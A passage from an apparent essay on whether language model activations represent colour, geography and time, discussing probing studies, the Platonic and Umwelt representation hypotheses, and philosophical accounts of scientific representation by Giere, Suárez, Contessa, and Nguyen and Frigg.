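Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied the method to three language models trained without images. They took the 18 most common colour names from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. For each name, they found the average position of its samples in CIELAB, a colour space with dimensions for lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. Distances in this space roughly match the differences people see. They also put each name into 366 simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the language models' activations.

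They also tested two simpler sources of word vectors. One was fastText, which gives each word a single fixed vector computed from a large body of text. The other recorded how strongly each colour word is associated with the words that appear within a few places of it.

| Source of word vectors | τ, best layer | τ, average over layers |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| ELECTRA | 0.23 | 0.16 |
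| fastText (no layers) | 0.23 | – |
| Neighbouring words, up to three away | 0.17 | – |
| Neighbouring words, one away | 0.14 | – |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two orderings agree on about 62 per cent of comparisons, when chance would give 50. The effect is modest but real, since it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. It came mostly from broad groups of colours. In both spaces violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from olive and black, but the ordering within such groups did not match consistently.

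Abdou and colleagues conclude that language models capture the structure of colour markedly better than simple word statistics do. This analysis gives that claim little support, because fastText scored about as well as the best layer of BERT and better than its average layer. Their other test, a linear mapping from activations to positions in CIELAB, favoured BERT and ELECTRA slightly more, with selectivity of 0.76 and 0.78 against 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler vectors. But this test represented each colour sample by a weighted average of the vectors for the names people gave it. The proportions of those names already contain a lot of information about the colour, so even random word vectors would probably have done well.

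The effect of size is more convincing. Scores for five versions of BERT ranged from 0.08 for the smallest to 0.24 for the largest. Larger versions have more layers to choose the best from, but the average layer also improved, from 0.04 to 0.19. Colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, like "red" in "Red Army", matched human perception less well, presumably because such phrases contain little information about colour.

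### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Three years later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reproduced the colour result in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* and added a comparison with images. They computed which colours tend to appear near each other in small photographs and got roughly the same arrangement as from text. They take this as an instance of a much more general hypothesis that networks with different training data and tasks are converging on one similarity structure because they are all modelling the same world.

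Their main evidence comes from captioned pictures on Wikipedia. A vision model processes each picture and a language model processes its caption. The researchers then list each item's k nearest neighbours in both models, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

score = average of |N_vision ∩ N_language| / k

The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is far above chance. But on average, more than eight of every ten neighbours still differ.

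They offer several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. Suppose that the world consists of separate events, and that each event has its own picture and its own word. Two pictures then occur close together exactly as often as the corresponding words do. A network that learns to distinguish pairs that occur together from random pairs does best when the similarity of a and b equals, up to a constant,

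log [P(a | b) / P(a)]

This measures how much more likely a is to occur near b than in general. The probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so a vision network and a language network should arrive at the same similarities. The argument applies only loosely, because real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and no picture shows that somebody believes in freedom of speech. It still predicts that fuller captions should improve the match, and they did in a preliminary test.

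Whether networks appear to converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some common measures give higher scores to wider networks even when the activations are pure noise. Deeper networks also score higher, because they have more pairs of layers and researchers usually report the best match among them. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the pictures and repeating the procedure, including the choice of layers. Scores on linear CKA, a popular measure that compares all the pairwise similarities at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

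*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour measures are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that two models share. On this measure, better models did converge, agreeing more on which items belong together. Requiring the distances between linked items to match as well weakened the agreement and flattened the trend, both locally and globally.

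All these comparisons involve fixed items such as pictures and captions. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined whether networks also converge on how states change after an action. In Weisberg's terms, the evidence so far concerns attributes, not mechanisms.

### The reply from ecology

*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* explains the same agreement differently. "Umwelt" is a biologist's term for the part of the world that an organism can sense and act on. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers but cannot see red, and a bigger brain would not let it see the flower as a human does. On this hypothesis, a network's architecture, data and training task determine its Umwelt, and two systems agree only where these constraints overlap. Current networks learn from photographs people took and text people wrote, and often sort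 objects into categories people named. They would therefore resemble each other, and human brains, even if there were no single best way to represent the world.

The colour result fits this explanation. CIELAB describes how colours look to humans, and describing how they look to a bee would require a different space. The photographs are not an independent check, because engineers design cameras' colour channels to suit human eyes. Text and images may agree about colour because human vision shaped both.

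The Platonic and Umwelt hypotheses are closer than they sound, since Huh and colleagues accept that specialised systems may not converge, and that networks cannot converge on information that only one of them receives. The hypotheses make different predictions about capable systems trained on very unusual data. Evidence that a large network trained on echolocation or smell arranged objects much as a language model does would favour the Platonic hypothesis. Lasting, systematic differences would favour the Umwelt hypothesis, provided that its defenders had said in advance which constraints should produce them. Otherwise they could explain almost any mixture of similarities and differences by choosing constraints afterwards.

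### Who chooses the respects

For Giere, the scientist chooses the respects in which a model should resemble its target, and for Weisberg the scientific community does. On the Platonic hypothesis, the world is supposed to determine them, but the dispute over measures shows how much still depends on researchers. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. On the Umwelt hypothesis, the system's own situation determines these respects, which makes it the most promising of the four accounts for activations. A training task can take the place of Giere's purpose P without anybody inside the network having a purpose.

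It is still hard to state in advance the respects in which a language model must resemble its target. Watson could say that the shape of his model mattered and the cardboard did not, because he had built it to have that shape. As Ruyant points out, the makers of a language model do not set its parameters with an interpretation in mind. Researchers can choose which aspects of the target to compare, as Abdou and colleagues did when they chose CIELAB, but they do not know which aspects of the activations to compare with them.

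The usual analysis avoids this choice by including every activation, which may hide a real match. In the colour study's linear mapping, about ten activations accounted for roughly 40 per cent of the variation in colour, and 30 to 40 accounted for about 70 per cent. The largest BERT has 1,024 activations per layer, most of which presumably carry information about other things. A low τ could therefore mean that the network does not track colour similarity, or that it does so only in a small part of its activations. A researcher could give more weight to the activations that fit the colours best, but this would again risk fitting noise, so the ranking would need testing on held-out colours.

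Even then, the weights would come from the colour data, not the network. But suppose that editing a few dozen activations changed which colour words the network predicted, and editing the others did not. The researcher would then have an independent reason to count those few dozen and ignore the rest, much as Watson ignored the cardboard.

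## Maps and timelines read out of language models

The colour space in Abdou and colleagues' study describes how colours look to people, so a match with it may partly reflect human vision. Places and dates avoid this problem, because latitude, longitude and the year of someone's death do not depend on how people see. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for representations of both in Llama-2 and Pythia, two families of general-purpose language models. They trained only the probes, so anything they found with them had come from the language models' ordinary training on text.

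### Coordinates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled six lists of names with known coordinates or dates. They ran each name through a model and recorded the activations at the name's last token. The table shows R² on held-out names for linear probes three-fifths of the way through the layers of the smallest and largest Llama-2 models (7 billion and 70 billion weights).

| Names | Number | Probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
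|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude, longitude | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | latitude, longitude | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude, longitude | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.564 | 0.746 |

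The probes used ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

The first sum is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which a probe might otherwise use to fit chance patterns in the examples. λ sets the size of the penalty. A penalty like this is needed because these models have between 4,096 and 8,192 activations per layer.

R² rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Llama-2 did much better than Pythia, probably because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. Nonlinear probes hardly improved on linear ones. Adding a question about the place's location made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R².

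### Whether the probe supplies the geography

A high score on held-out names does not show that the network arranges places as a map does. Suppose it has one direction for "in Portugal", another for "in Japan" and so on, with no country's direction closer to any other's. A probe could still learn to compute

latitude ≈ 39 × (in Portugal) + 36 × (in Japan) + …

where each bracket is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. This would put every place near the middle of its country, and R² would be high. But the network would contain only a list of countries, and the probe would have learned the geography from its training labels.

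Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving out all the places in one country while fitting the probe. If the model held only a list of countries, the probe would have no basis for placing the missing one. They measured the result by proximity error, the share of places whose predictions land closer to the target's true location than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out whole countries, and from 0.262 to 0.433 when they left out boroughs of New York. Leaving out whole centuries raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119.

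When a country was left out of their training data, the probes tended to put it in the right direction from the rest of the world but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network had learned the relative arrangement and the probe had memorised how to convert it into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of groups that cross national borders, such as "in southern Europe", could produce the same result. The probes also carried over fairly well to kinds of place missing from their training data, with the error rising from 0.113 to 0.147.

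Finally, the researchers looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. Some of these neurons tracked location or date fairly well by themselves. In one test, Llama-2-7B had to continue the name of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", and fixing one time neuron at different values changed the decade it predicted. Switching off one space neuron did the most damage to predictions of climate codes in articles about tropical towns. Switching off another did the most damage where the next word was "Europe". These effects fit neurons for location, but they would also fit neurons for climate vocabulary and for writing about Europe. (Other researchers have since edited spatial activations directly, which is a better test of whether the network uses them.)

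Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though not a model of what causes what. They presented this as evidence against the view that these models learn only a huge collection of superficial statistics. The main rival explanation is that superficial statistics already contain a rough map.

### What a name gives away

Some of the score does not even require statistics about words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, gave a decoder only the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each name. A place whose name ends in "-shire", for example, is probably in Britain. On the worldwide list this decoder reached an R² of 0.61. Garg treats that as a floor and asks how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the probe covers:

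(R² − floor) / (1 − floor)

For places worldwide, the Llama-2 probes recovered from the activations 70 to 77 per cent of what spelling left unexplained. For New York, however, spelling alone scored 0.33, with a margin of error from 0.29 to 0.37. The smaller model's score of 0.22 is below that range, and the larger model's 0.36 is within it. The larger model's improvement may only reflect better use of borough names and street numbers, although Gurnee and Tegmark took it as a hint that language models might eventually form detailed maps of individual cities.

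In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite direction and also found little sign of city maps. They asked three recent models to describe a location in Los Angeles or London, then compared the answers with Airbnb listings. Before further training, two of the models scored worse than descriptions picked at random from other listings. This is weak evidence about geography, because the random descriptions were already in the style of a listing and could have scored higher for that reason.

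Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the rival explanation more directly, using static word embeddings. Like fastText's vectors in the colour study, these are fixed vectors that reflect which words appear near one another. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. Three standard sets of vectors scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on the worldwide list and between 0.42 and 0.57 on year of death.

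The word associations behind these scores are often easy to understand. The vectors for places further east were closer to those for British spellings, such as "organising" and "centred", while the vectors for places further west were closer to those for the names of American universities. Words like "Mozambican" and "dengue" were associated with the south. Each of these words is more common in writing about some parts of the world than others, though none is a coordinate.

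Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. The next table compares the methods on names that have such a vector. Its R² column gives the score, and its error column gives the median error.

| Source of vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Error (km) | R², year of death | Error (years) |
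|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia on places and Llama-2-7B on dates. They do on R², but Pythia's typical error for places is half that of the article vectors. R² depends heavily on the few worst misses, so two methods can have the same score even if one puts most places much closer to their true locations. The comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways, which Barenholtz acknowledges. A language model must determine which place a name refers to, whereas this is already settled for the article vectors. The article vectors were also computed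 from Wikipedia, the source of most of the names.

The two baselines measure different things. Garg's floor measures how much of the answer is in the input, which is what matters for the *learned* condition in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition. The worldwide map meets that condition, since the letters in "Lisbon" do not contain its latitude. Static embeddings are trained on billions of words, so a good score for them shows that a very simple kind of learning from text is enough to get a rough version of the answer, not that the answer was in the name.

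The network's layers still add a lot. When Barenholtz averaged Llama-2-7B's own input vectors over all the tokens in a name, before any layer had processed them, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static embeddings. The later layers raised both to 0.88.

### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz argues that the language models' layers mostly improved the sorting of places into countries and of people into centuries. To test how well sorting alone can predict locations, Barenholtz calculated the score of a hypothetical predictor that is given each place's true country and always outputs the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any of the language models. A similar predictor that is given each person's century scores 1.00 after rounding.

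Predictions can therefore reach an R² of 0.9 without containing any information about where places are within their countries. To measure within-country accuracy separately, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predictions and from the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. The correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude with Llama-2-7B, and about 0.05 with GloVe. No method put people from the same century in a meaningful order.

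The argument is much stronger for countries than for centuries, because a network can encode that a town is in Portugal without encoding where Portugal is, whereas a century is already an approximate date. The death years span nearly 2,800 years, so putting people in the right century is most of what a timeline of that length needs to do. Llama-2-7B does not do even this reliably, because its typical error is about a century.

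The correlations within countries also understate what the activations contain, because a probe fitted to the whole world reduces its total error mainly by getting countries right. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. They fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when Barenholtz also removed what GloVe could explain. Llama-2-7B therefore encodes a fair amount about positions within countries, and GloVe accounts for only part of it. The map is still crude, since a correlation of 0.55 corresponds to about 30 per cent of the variation. The correlations could also come from grouping places by smaller regions, such as American states.

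Barenholtz's hardest test left out one continent at a time. Every method did worse than guessing the average of the held-out places. For Llama-2-7B, R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and when the Americas were missing from the training data, its typical error in longitude was over 150 degrees. Results for time were somewhat better. With one of five periods missing, the typical error was 97 to 133 years for the three middle periods, but 509 years for the earliest and 337 for the latest.

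A probe fitted to four continents did not work on the fifth. It would have worked if the network encoded latitude and longitude along two straight directions and the probe had found them. But a map inside a network might be curved, and there is a mathematical reason to expect it to be.

### Twelve months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from how often words appear near one another. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which i and j occur together. They measure the excess over chance by

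Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is zero if the two words are independent. It is close to log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ), the same quantity that appears in Huh and colleagues' argument for convergence between vision and language models. Static embedding methods such as word2vec learn vectors whose dot products roughly reproduce it:

wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ Mᵢⱼ

The main assumption is that, for words such as months or years, M depends only on the distance in time between the two words. January and March then have the same excess as June and August. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, and found that it describes months and years in English Wikipedia well. The problem is then to arrange vectors so that their dot products depend only on that distance.

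For months, this takes only school trigonometry. Number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and let g be the gap between two months, counted whichever way round the year is shorter. As a simple example, suppose that M is 1 when the gap is zero and halves with each extra month, so that it is 1/2 for neighbours and 1/64 for months half a year apart. Any pattern like this, which repeats every year and is the same in both directions, is a sum of cosines. Here the sum is

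M(g) = 0.25 + 0.33 cos 30°g + 0.16 cos 60°g + 0.10 cos 90°g + 0.07 cos 120°g + 0.06 cos 150°g + 0.03 cos 180°g

Now take the term with 30°. For months m and n,

cos 30°(m − n) = cos 30°m cos 30°n + sin 30°m sin 30°n

The right-hand side is the dot product of two points on a circle, one at an angle of 30°m and the other at 30°n. So twelve months spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius √0.33, or about 0.57, have exactly the dot products that this term requires. Each later cosine needs extra dimensions, in which the months go round two, three or more times a year. The constant 0.25 affects all months equally and disappears when researchers subtract the average vector. What remains is

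wₘ = (0.57 cos 30°m, 0.57 sin 30°m, 0.40 cos 60°m, 0.40 sin 60°m, …)

The first two coordinates vary most, so they are the ones that a researcher would normally plot:

| Month | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0° | 0.57 | 0 |
| February | 30° | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| April | 90° | 0 | 0.57 |
| July | 180° | −0.57 | 0 |
| October | 270° | 0 | −0.57 |
| December | 330° | 0.50 | −0.29 |

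December ends up as close to January as February does. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted circle both in static vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. May was out of place in the static vectors because "may" is also a verb. A language model can use context to correct this. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, May moved towards its proper place on the circle over successive layers.

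### From waves to coordinates

Years form a line instead of a loop, but each coordinate of their vectors is also a wave across the whole period, and the slowest waves have the largest amplitudes. In Wikipedia's vectors, the waves have kinks at the two world wars because people write so much about the wars that the symmetry partly breaks down.

A linear probe can turn waves into dates by adding them up. If x is a position scaled to run from −1 to 1, then

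x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

A probe that uses only the first n of these waves has an R² of

(6/π²)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which is 0.61 for one wave, 0.83 for three and 0.94 for ten. This is the result for a loop, where the jump from the end back to the beginning causes most of the error. A line can do better. If its slowest wave rises all the way from the first year to the last, that wave alone gives an R² of about 0.99. Maps need more waves because they have two dimensions, and the error shrinks more slowly as the probe uses more directions. Karkada and colleagues found slow waves of this kind across the 48 contiguous American states too, though they compared the patterns only by eye. In Gemma they also set aside the direction with the most variation, because it separated states with one-token names from states with two-token names.

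So a linear probe can recover dates and coordinates with a high R² from vectors that contain only information about which words occur together. The same mathematics makes the probe's failure on held-out continents harder to interpret. A sum of waves that follows a straight line over one stretch will usually bend away from it further on, so a probe fitted to four continents could miss the fifth even if the places formed a perfectly regular but curved map. The failure is strong evidence against straight directions for latitude and longitude, but much weaker evidence against a map of some other shape.

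Latitude and longitude may be the wrong description, because they put Fiji and Samoa, which are neighbours in the Pacific, at opposite edges of the map. *There is a globe in your LLM*, a forum post that follows up Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, instead fits linear probes to each place's x, y and z coordinates on a globe. The wave argument gives some reason to prefer these coordinates, since they would be the slowest waves if places were spread evenly over the Earth and co-occurrence fell with distance. As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, the choice of labels can affect whether a network's geometry looks simple.

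### The season behind the words

The circle of months does not depend solely on sentences that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set the excess co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero and recomputed the vectors, with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They left May out of this calculation. The other months still formed a circle in the right order.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each word i is most common at some time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

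P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is now a function that peaks at zero and falls off on either side. If words depend on one another only through the season, then averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)(1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ))

for some function K that depends only on the difference between the two times. The symmetry that the earlier argument assumed is now a consequence of a hidden variable, the season, which affects thousands of words. Deleting the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly changes such a pattern. In a smaller test, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

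This weakens the contrast between superficial statistics and a model of the world. Words for winter things occur together because of winter, so the statistics have the structure of the year. A structure learned from text can still represent the year, just as a tree's rings can record past droughts even though they are a by-product of how wood grows. But finding the structure does not establish that it represents the year, because the circle would look the same if it represented only the habits of people who write about the seasons. Barenholtz says that the results do not show that language models lack internal models of the world, only that a successful probe cannot determine whether they have them.

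Research on photographs also suggests that text is an important source of this geography. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could read the location of a photograph from models trained on images with text, but did much worse with models trained on images alone. Nonlinear probes did not close the gap.

### Dates and places without trained probes

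A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can always learn some geography from its labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, avoided this by not training a probe at all. They used commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. To build an axis for time, they took a few pairs of texts, one late (p) and one early (q), and added up the differences:

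d = Σ(p − q)

They then ranked all the other texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors to d. With three pairs of State of the Union addresses given between 1988 and 2019, the better of two models ranked the speeches with a Kendall's τ of 0.79 against their true order. For famous places around the world, two pairs were enough for a τ of 0.62 on latitude and 0.80 on longitude. A τ of 0.80 means that the ranking put about nine out of ten pairs of places in the right order.

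They also found signs that longitude forms a loop. An axis built for the stretch from Tokyo east across the Pacific to Manhattan ordered cities with a τ of 0.85. If the vectors had followed a flat map, Los Angeles would have been further from Tokyo than Manhattan is, and the American cities would have appeared in reverse order.

With so few examples, the method has almost no room to memorise where countries are, so the order must already be in the vectors. It is less clear whether that order represents time. A 2003 speech mentions different wars and politicians from a 1995 speech, and Feuerstein and colleagues list this drift of topics as a possible explanation. In preliminary tests, the signal survived when they masked years, events and people's names. In news articles from 2020 to 2025, however, their axes could order dates between the examples but not reliably dates before or after them.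 They conclude that the order is local and depends on the events of the period. This fits the probe results, which were much better for the middle periods of history than for the earliest and latest.

### How similar, and to what

On Giere's account, a claim of similarity must specify in what respects and to what degree two things are similar. The activations of Llama-2-7B resemble a map in the relative positions of countries and regions, closely enough for a probe to put half the places within about 760 kilometres of their true positions. They resemble a map much less within countries. Within New York City, even the activations of the much larger Llama-2-70B have not shown a resemblance beyond what the spelling of place names would produce. For historical figures, the resemblance is to a timeline, with a typical error of about a century. These are old models, and Barenholtz tested nothing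 larger than Llama-2-7B, so current models may well do better.

All these figures come from probes that use whichever directions fit best. The directions that encode a place's country account for only a fifth to a quarter of the variation in the activations, and those that encode a person's century account for less than 4 per cent. The activations would therefore have little similarity to a map or a timeline on a measure like Weisberg's that gave equal weight to everything in them. As with colour, ignoring the rest of the variation would be easier to justify if the network turned out to use these directions.

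It is harder to say what the activations resemble. A map of the Earth is mostly the same as a map of which places people mention together, and translation symmetry amounts to assuming that the two match. They differ for places that people associate with somewhere far away. French Guiana, for example, is on the coast of South America, but it is part of France and uses the euro. Barenholtz recommends testing probes on such places, whose locations differ from what their names and associations suggest. If a network's activations put French Guiana next to Suriname despite its associations with Paris, they would resemble the Earth in a way that simple word associations do not.

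## Inferentialist accounts and the question of who draws the inference

It is hard to say how similar a network's activations must be to a map before they represent the places on it. Inferentialists focus instead on whether somebody can draw conclusions about the target (here, the places) by reasoning with the vehicle (the activations).

### Suárez's two conditions

Having rejected isomorphism and similarity as definitions of representation, Suárez proposed two conditions of his own. A vehicle A represents a target B only if

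(i) A's representational force points towards B, and
(ii) competent and informed agents can use A to draw specific inferences about B.

Representational force is A's capacity to lead such an agent to think about B. It depends partly on how people intend to use A, so one object can have different forces in different settings. For example, a spiral staircase can represent a spring or the structure of DNA.

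An inference is specific if an arbitrarily chosen sign would not have supported it equally well, which excludes mere labels. Suppose a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. Moving the pens across the paper shows that the ships' courses may cross and that the ships may collide. If the pens stood for the sea and the paper for the ships, nobody could work this out.

Force makes representation directional, since A can point towards B without B pointing back. Condition (ii) allows for error because it requires agents to reason correctly, not to reach true conclusions. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a Union Jack at a royal parade. A careful viewer might conclude that he is British, which is false, but the photograph still represents him.

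Condition (ii) does not require anyone to draw the inferences. It requires only that A have an internal structure that would allow them, and Suárez adds that this does not depend on any agent existing. Condition (i) does depend on agents, because an object has no representational force unless somebody intends to use it.

Suárez offers the conditions as necessary, not sufficient. He thinks each case will usually also involve something stronger, such as isomorphism or similarity, but that this will vary between cases. He compares this view with deflationary theories of truth, which deny that all true sentences share a deep property.

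### One map and three fuller accounts

Other philosophers have tried to explain how the inferences work. A map of the London Underground shows where they differ.

*Models and Representation* (Hughes 1997) divides modelling into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. On the London Underground map, circles denote stations. The traveller then demonstrates something about the map itself, such as that a single dark blue line passes through both Holborn and Finsbury Park. Finally, the traveller interprets this as a claim about trains, that the journey requires no change. Hughes had physics in mind, where the demonstration is usually a calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed the three steps as a helpful way to examine a model, not as a definition.

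Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, does give a definition. The map represents the network for a particular user if and only if that user interprets the map in terms of the network. In the usual kind of interpretation, the user takes the map to denote the network and pairs each relevant object on the map with exactly one object in the network. The user also pairs up the relevant properties and relations. These pairings provide rules of inference. If v₁, …, vₙ on the map stand for t₁, …, tₙ in the network, and the relation V stands for the relation T, the user may infer

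T(t₁, …, tₙ) if and only if V(v₁, …, vₙ)

A coloured line connects Holborn to Bethnal Green on the map, so the user may infer that direct trains run between them.

This rule looks just like the condition for isomorphism, but an isomorphism exists only if the statement is true. Contessa requires only that the user reason in accordance with it, so his account allows for error. He calls an inference valid if it follows the rules, and sound if its conclusion is also true. From a map printed in the 1930s, a traveller can validly infer that no direct train runs between Euston and Oxford Circus. The inference is unsound today because the Victoria line now connects them. His account also allows the map to represent the network without the network representing the map, since interpreting the first in terms of the second does not involve doing the reverse.

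The one-to-one pairing creates problems, however. Nguyen and Frigg (2022), in *Scientific Representation*, point to a standard model of phase transitions, such as boiling, that contains infinitely many sites. Nobody can pair these one-to-one with the finite number of molecules in a pot of water, yet physicists learn a great deal from the model. A strict reading also makes some errors impossible. If green on a map stands for forest and the area has no forest left, the user has nothing there for green to denote, so the map cannot misrepresent the area as forested.

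Nguyen and Frigg's own account is called DEKI, for denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. The Underground map denotes the network. It exemplifies some of its own features, meaning it both has them and refers to them, as a paint sample does with its colour. The order of stations along a line is such a feature, but the weight of the paper is not. A key converts these features into features of the network, for example light blue into "Victoria line". The user then imputes the converted features to the network, and may be wrong.

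Keys are more interesting for scale models. Suppose an engineer tows a 1:100 wooden model through a tank to find out what resistance the real ship will meet at 10 metres per second. Multiplying the measured resistance by 100 gives the wrong answer. William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer, found that a ship and its model make the same pattern of waves only if they move at different speeds:

model speed = ship speed × √(model length / ship length)

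Here the model should move at 10 × √(1/100), or 1 metre per second. Suppose it meets a resistance of 1.5 newtons at that speed, and that friction accounts for 1.2 of them according to a separate formula of Froude's. The other 0.3 newtons come from making waves. To convert this part, the engineer needs the displacement of each hull, which is the amount of water it pushes aside:

ship's wave resistance = model's wave resistance × (ship's displacement / model's displacement)

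A ship 100 times as long displaces a million (100³) times as much water, so its wave resistance is 300,000 newtons. The engineer then calculates the ship's friction and adds it. Nguyen and Frigg use this example against accounts based on resemblance, because the engineer relies on a known mismatch between model and ship. A defender of those accounts could fairly reply that the method works only because the two hulls have the same shape and make the same waves.

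### Why the inferences succeed, and who may stipulate

Contessa complains that Suárez leaves our ability to reason with models "as mysterious and unfathomable as soothsaying or divination". Suárez can answer that he rejects only a general explanation, and that each case will have its own. Nguyen and Frigg would still like to see the explanations for particular models. They also point out that the natural counterpart of truth is accurate representation, not representation in general, so deflationism about truth does not obviously support deflationism about representation.

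Contessa's rules explain why a traveller may draw a conclusion from the map, but not why the conclusion is usually true, which he says requires a further account. DEKI doesn't explain this either. It includes a key but doesn't specify which key works, and Froude had to tow planks and models through water to find out. Structure and similarity help explain why such conclusions are true. The Underground map is reliable because its lines connect the same stations as the trains do. An inferentialist can therefore accept much of what structuralists claim, as an explanation of why some representations are good.

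A second complaint is that these accounts let people stipulate too freely. Contessa considers a person who applies Rutherford's model of the atom to a hockey puck on a frozen pond, with the electron standing for the puck and the nucleus for the ice. The person may then infer that the puck has a negative charge and orbits the ice. Contessa accepts that the model represents the puck, though entirely unfaithfully. He argues that scientists have sincerely proposed models that turned out to be almost as wrong, and nobody says that those models stopped representing their targets. The puck model differs only in being useless. This position is consistent, but it makes representation very easy to achieve.

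Ruyant objects that if the user's intentions settle the target, misuse becomes impossible. On that view, a tourist who navigates Brussels with a map of Lisbon has a terrible map of Brussels, when it seems obvious that the tourist has a good map of Lisbon. Ruyant therefore holds that norms of use determine the target, and that these norms may come from a model's makers, institutions or settled practice. Suárez's 2024 book, *Inference and Representation*, also ties force to social practice. But according to its review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, anything can still represent anything else if the practice allows it. A whole community could therefore change what a map represents, even though one tourist could not.

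This choice affects how we judge the 1930s Underground map. On Contessa's account, the map misrepresents today's network. On a norm-based view, one could say that it accurately represents the old network and that today's traveller is misusing it. The two views differ over whether the map or the traveller is at fault when the traveller gets lost.

### Three candidate reasoners

All these accounts refer to an agent or user, and for a language model there are at least three candidates. The table uses Llama-2-7B and the location of Lisbon as its example.

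| Reasoner | Vehicle | What might direct it at Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| A person who chats with the model | The text it produces | The person's intentions, or norms of use |
| A researcher with a probe | The activations | The researcher's choice of what to predict |
| The network's later layers | The activations | The history of training |

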